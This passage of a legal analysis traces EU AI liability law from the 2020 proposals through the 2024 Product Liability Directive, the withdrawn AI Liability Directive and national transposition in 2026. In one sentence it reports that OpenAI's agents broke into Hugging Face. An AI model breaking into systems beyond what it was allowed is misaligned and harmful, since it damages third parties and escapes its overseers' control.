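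Someone bears the cost of those accidents under either rule, and without strict liability it is the pedestrian with the broken wrist. The sceptics' argument is strongest where a new system prevents more accidents than it causes, since a higher price might delay its use and leave more people injured. It is weaker as an argument for codes of conduct. A code may prevent some accidents, and a court might treat a breach as a sign of carelessness, but a code does not give the pedestrian a right to be paid.

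**Reversing the burden of proof.** The main argument for reversal is that the defendant usually has the evidence. This is a good argument when the defendant is a manufacturer that holds the test records and the source code, but less convincing when it is a small gardening company that bought a robot lawnmower and understands it no better than the victim does. The company could lose because it cannot explain someone else's software. The triggers in the Report reduce this problem, since the burden would be reversed only if the company had broken a safety duty or failed to keep or share the data. However, a company may still fail to keep a log because the manufacturer never built one in.

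Companies complained that record-keeping would slow development and expose trade secrets. They said keeping everything would be unworkable because developers constantly change their data and software versions. They also said long-term storage could conflict with people's right to have their personal data deleted.

Renda and colleagues estimated that the record-keeping requirement would cost about EUR 4,390 for an AI product that cost EUR 170,000 to develop, or less than 3% of the development cost. The estimate covers staff time, including a small share of a data officer's salary, but not the cost of storing large datasets, which was part of the companies' objection.

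The objection is mainly about training data. A victim needs a record of what the system did around the time of the accident, which is usually much smaller. The study by Renda and colleagues listed such a log, available on request to an affected person, among the things a future regulation might require. The log could still expose trade secrets or private information, such as a delivery robot's video of passers-by, but a court could limit who sees it.

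**Dividing responsibility between companies.** In *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, the Scottish Government agreed with the principle that each obligation should fall on whoever is best placed to address the risk. It warned that this becomes complicated when one company builds another's AI into its product, or when the system receives continuous updates.

The Commission had stated that principle for regulatory duties but left open who should compensate victims. The two questions should be kept separate because a regulator can decide in advance that the developer must test the software and the operator must supervise it, while a victim has to choose whom to sue after the accident. If the law made only the "best placed" company liable, she would first have to find out which one that was. It would be easier for her if she could claim the full amount from any company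 that might be responsible and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

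## Which options became law, October 2020 to December 2026

By December 2026 EU law included most of the options for producers but none of those for national law. The Commission had put the two groups into separate bills in 2022, and only the bill on producers passed.

### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament cannot propose EU laws, but it can ask the Commission to do so. It made such a request on 20 October 2020 by passing a resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, with a draft law attached. The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions.

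The draft mainly covered operators, because Parliament thought that someone who runs an AI system controls a risk much as a car owner does. Operators of high-risk AI would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. They could escape liability only by proving force majeure (an event outside anyone's control), not by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. The Commission would keep a closed list of high-risk systems and review it at least every six months.

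In return, the European Parliament wanted to cap compensation at EUR 2 million for death or injury and EUR 1 million for property damage and some financial losses. All the victims of one accident would share these amounts. If a driverless bus seriously injured 20 people, they could get at most EUR 100,000 each on average from the operator and would have to claim any remaining compensation from other defendants.

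For all other AI, the court would presume that the operator was at fault. The operator could rebut this by showing that it chose a suitable system, started it up properly, monitored it and installed every update. This largely answers the worry that a small gardening company would have to explain software it did not write, since the company would only have to prove what it did itself. But if a hacker caused the harm and nobody could trace the hacker or make them pay, the operator would have to pay instead.

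### The second consultation and the two bills

The Commission ran another public consultation from 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022. It asked about strict liability, insurance and the burden of proof, which the 2020 questionnaire had left out. It received 233 responses, about a fifth as many as in 2020. Citizens, consumer organisations and academics strongly supported both easing claimants' burden of proof and introducing strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate. Businesses, especially smaller firms, were more willing to accept easing the burden of proof, but warned against reversing it completely.

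On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives, one to replace the 1985 Product Liability Directive and another, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove under national law. It had prepared a separate impact assessment for each. It described the two as complementary, but because they were separate proposals, one could fail without the other.

For national law, the European Commission compared three packages:

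- easier proof for victims of AI;
- easier proof, plus strict liability for AI with a specific risk profile, possibly with compulsory insurance;
- easier proof now, and a later review of whether to add strict liability and insurance.

The Commission preferred to make it easier for claimants to prove their case and to review later whether strict liability was needed. This fitted the evidence, since most of the systems in question were not yet on the market and there were no court cases to learn from. Easier proof was also the only measure with much support on both sides in the consultation. But the review was not due until five years after member states had to apply the new rules, so strict liability would probably not have come before the 2030s.

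### What the 2024 Directive changes for producers

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (the 2024 Directive), on 23 October 2024. It includes nearly everything the Report had suggested for producers and goes further on some points.

**Software.** Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. The European Parliament and Council explained in the preamble that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A digital service that a product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, counts as a component. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for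 its defects.

Under the 2024 Directive, information is not a product, so nobody is strictly liable for the content of an e-book. It is less clear how courts will treat a chatbot that gives someone dangerous medical advice, since the chatbot is software but the advice is information.

Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer is able to supply updates, which could be the whole life of many connected products. Article 7 also requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, in the text that the Council of the European Union prepared for signature,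 a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

Under Article 17, a substantial modification also restarts the ten-year limit on claims, but smaller updates do not. Victims whose injuries are slow to appear now have up to 25 years to claim.

**Missing security updates.** Manufacturers also lose the later-defect defence if the product is unsafe because they failed to supply a necessary update, although the 2024 Directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates. The test is whether the manufacturer is able to supply updates, so announcing the end of support might not end its liability. In its *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith advised companies to document such decisions.

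A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the hacker who exploited the weakness. But it may owe less, or nothing, if the victim carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the harm.

Under Article 9, a victim who has sued and presented a plausible case can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may attend a hearing. It can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. The defendant can ask for the victim's evidence too. Someone who has not yet sued and is still working out whom to sue gets no access under Article 9, though national law may already provide it.

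The burden of proof stays with victims, but Article 10 lets them rely on several presumptions, each of which the defendant can rebut:

| What happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The product was defective |
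| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of these was too difficult to prove |

The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove is probably the most important one for AI. The Council of the European Union text gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that can justify the presumption. Victims do not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes their case hard to prove. They still need enough evidence to show that a defect is likely, and courts will have to decide how much is enough.

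The expert group's proposal on logs became law in a narrower form. If the law requires a product to keep logs and the product has no means of doing so, the court presumes a defect. This presumption does not apply if no law requires logs.

Lawmakers kept the development-risk defence, against the expert group's advice, but made it harder to use. It used to depend only on the state of knowledge when the product went into circulation. Article 11 now adds the period in which the manufacturer controls the product, but joins the two with "or", so a manufacturer might argue that the earlier date is enough. The preamble leaves this unclear, since one passage mentions only the period of control and another repeats both alternatives. If courts decide that the whole period of control counts, a manufacturer that put a product into circulation in 2027, when nobody knew of the problem, could not use the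 defence if researchers published the problem in 2029 and the manufacturer could still have sent out a fix.

Member states may keep their existing exceptions to the defence. They may add new ones only for specific types of product, and only where this serves the public interest and is proportionate.

**Damage.** The EUR 500 threshold is gone, so the cyclist could now claim for the EUR 400 bicycle. Victims can also claim for medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property they use partly for work, and for lost or corrupted data they do not use professionally. The man in Bulgaria with the broken hard disk would now have a clear right to claim for his data, but would still have to prove it had been on the disk.

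Companies still cannot claim under the 2024 Directive, and purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy does not by itself give anyone a claim. The Directive therefore leaves out much of the harm that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are likely to cause. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses their money.

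### The delivery robot under the new law

If the parcel company bought its robots after 8 December 2026, the injured pedestrian would have a much better claim against the manufacturer than she had in 2020. Clean logs from before the update would no longer give the manufacturer a defence, because the update was software within its control. She could also sue the firm that made the vision system, and claim the full amount from either company.

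She would argue that driving into a person is an obvious malfunction, so a defect should be presumed. The manufacturer might reply that this presumption is for simpler cases, such as the exploding glass bottle mentioned in the preamble. If the court agreed, she could still demand the test records. If these were too complex to settle the matter, she could try to show that a defect was likely. The manufacturer's best remaining argument would be the development-risk defence, for which it would have to prove that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the problem.

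Her position against the parcel company would not change. That matters if the robot worked properly and the accident happened because an employee was not watching it carefully enough, or if the manufacturer has gone bankrupt. The 2024 Directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, so she still lacks the protection that someone hit by a delivery van would have.

### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

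The AI Liability Directive would have helped her against the parcel company. It had two main parts, disclosure of evidence and a presumed causal link.

The disclosure rule applied only to high-risk AI as defined in the AI Act, the EU regulation that grew out of the White Paper's plans for new requirements. Someone who suspected that such a system had harmed them could ask the company for evidence. If the company refused, they could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing for compensation. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had broken the relevant duty of care.

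To use the presumption of a causal link, the pedestrian would have to prove that the parcel company broke a legal duty to supervise its robots and that the robot's failure to stop broke her wrist. The court could then presume that the poor supervision led to the robot's failure to stop, provided that this was reasonably likely, and the company could try to prove otherwise. For AI that was not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

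The bill was therefore quite modest. Victims would still have had to prove fault unless a company withheld evidence, and finding someone at fault was one of the main difficulties the Report had identified. Member states could also have kept rules more generous to victims, so the bill would have reduced the differences between countries without removing them. However, it covered any harm that national law compensates, including discrimination. The woman rejected by a biased recruitment system could have used it to find out what had gone wrong.

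In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the bill because it foresaw no agreement on it. It did so later that year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, described the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

Supporters of withdrawal could say that the EU had just adopted the AI Act and the 2024 Directive and should see how they worked before adding a third law. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member in charge of the bill in Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. Opponents also feared that national rules would diverge.

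Waiting seems reasonable for injuries caused by defective products, which the 2024 Directive covers well. The case for waiting is weaker for discrimination and for harm caused by careless operators, because the Directive does not cover these and experience with it will reveal little about them. The same bill included the review of strict liability and compulsory insurance, so the Commission no longer had a date for returning to those options either.

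### The October 2026 debate

Parliament took up the argument again on 22 October 2026, in a debate on a global framework for AI. Stanciuc reported that the argument split the parties supporting Commission President von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. She said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it junk and hold the manufacturer liable.

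Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook, parts of which were not yet in force. She had led Parliament's work on a package that weakened the AI Act and delayed a core part of it.

If defective AI software burns down a house, its maker will be strictly liable under the 2024 Product Liability Directive, just as the maker of a defective charger would be. The AI Act mostly sets duties for companies and penalties for breaching them, and does not give victims a general right to compensation. A breach of the Act may help victims prove that a product was defective, but only in claims for the kinds of damage that the Directive covers.

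Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. The 2024 Directive applies only once a company has supplied a product in the EU or started using it there commercially, so harm from a system still under development may fall outside it. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the Directive even if the agents had been on sale, because it is a company. Stanciuc noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

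The Italian Socialist Brando Benifei also argued for new rules that month in an interview with Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). They discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility among the many companies involved in one AI system. As of early December, the Commission had not proposed a replacement.

### National laws before the December deadline

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the 2024 Directive into national law, and many were late. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Twelve others had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

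Germany followed in October. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced that the Bundestag, the German parliament, would vote on 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirmed that the law passed that week. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported that the law would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's government consulted on a draft until 12 November but still had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

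Delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Until Austria passes its law, someone injured there by a faulty app may have to rely on the old Austrian rules. Courts must interpret those rules in line with the 2024 Directive where they can, and the victim might be able to seek compensation from the state for its delay, but either route is less certain than a claim under a new statute.

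The national laws will also differ somewhat, although the 2024 Directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient. The survey *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) found that nine countries had chosen to keep the development-risk defence, some with exceptions, while Finland's draft left it out. Finland's draft also limited courts to evidence that already exists, whereas Denmark's let them order a company to compile new documents from its records. Reed Smith noted that Finland and Sweden had worded the test of "excessive difficulties" less strictly, which could make the presumption easier for victims there to use. The 2024 Directive does not expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

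Even in countries that meet the deadline, the new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December, which had left products first sold on that day under neither directive. A robot sold in November 2026 stays under the 1985 Directive, unless someone later modifies it so substantially that it counts as a new product. Courts will therefore have to apply the old rules alongside the new ones until at least late 2036.
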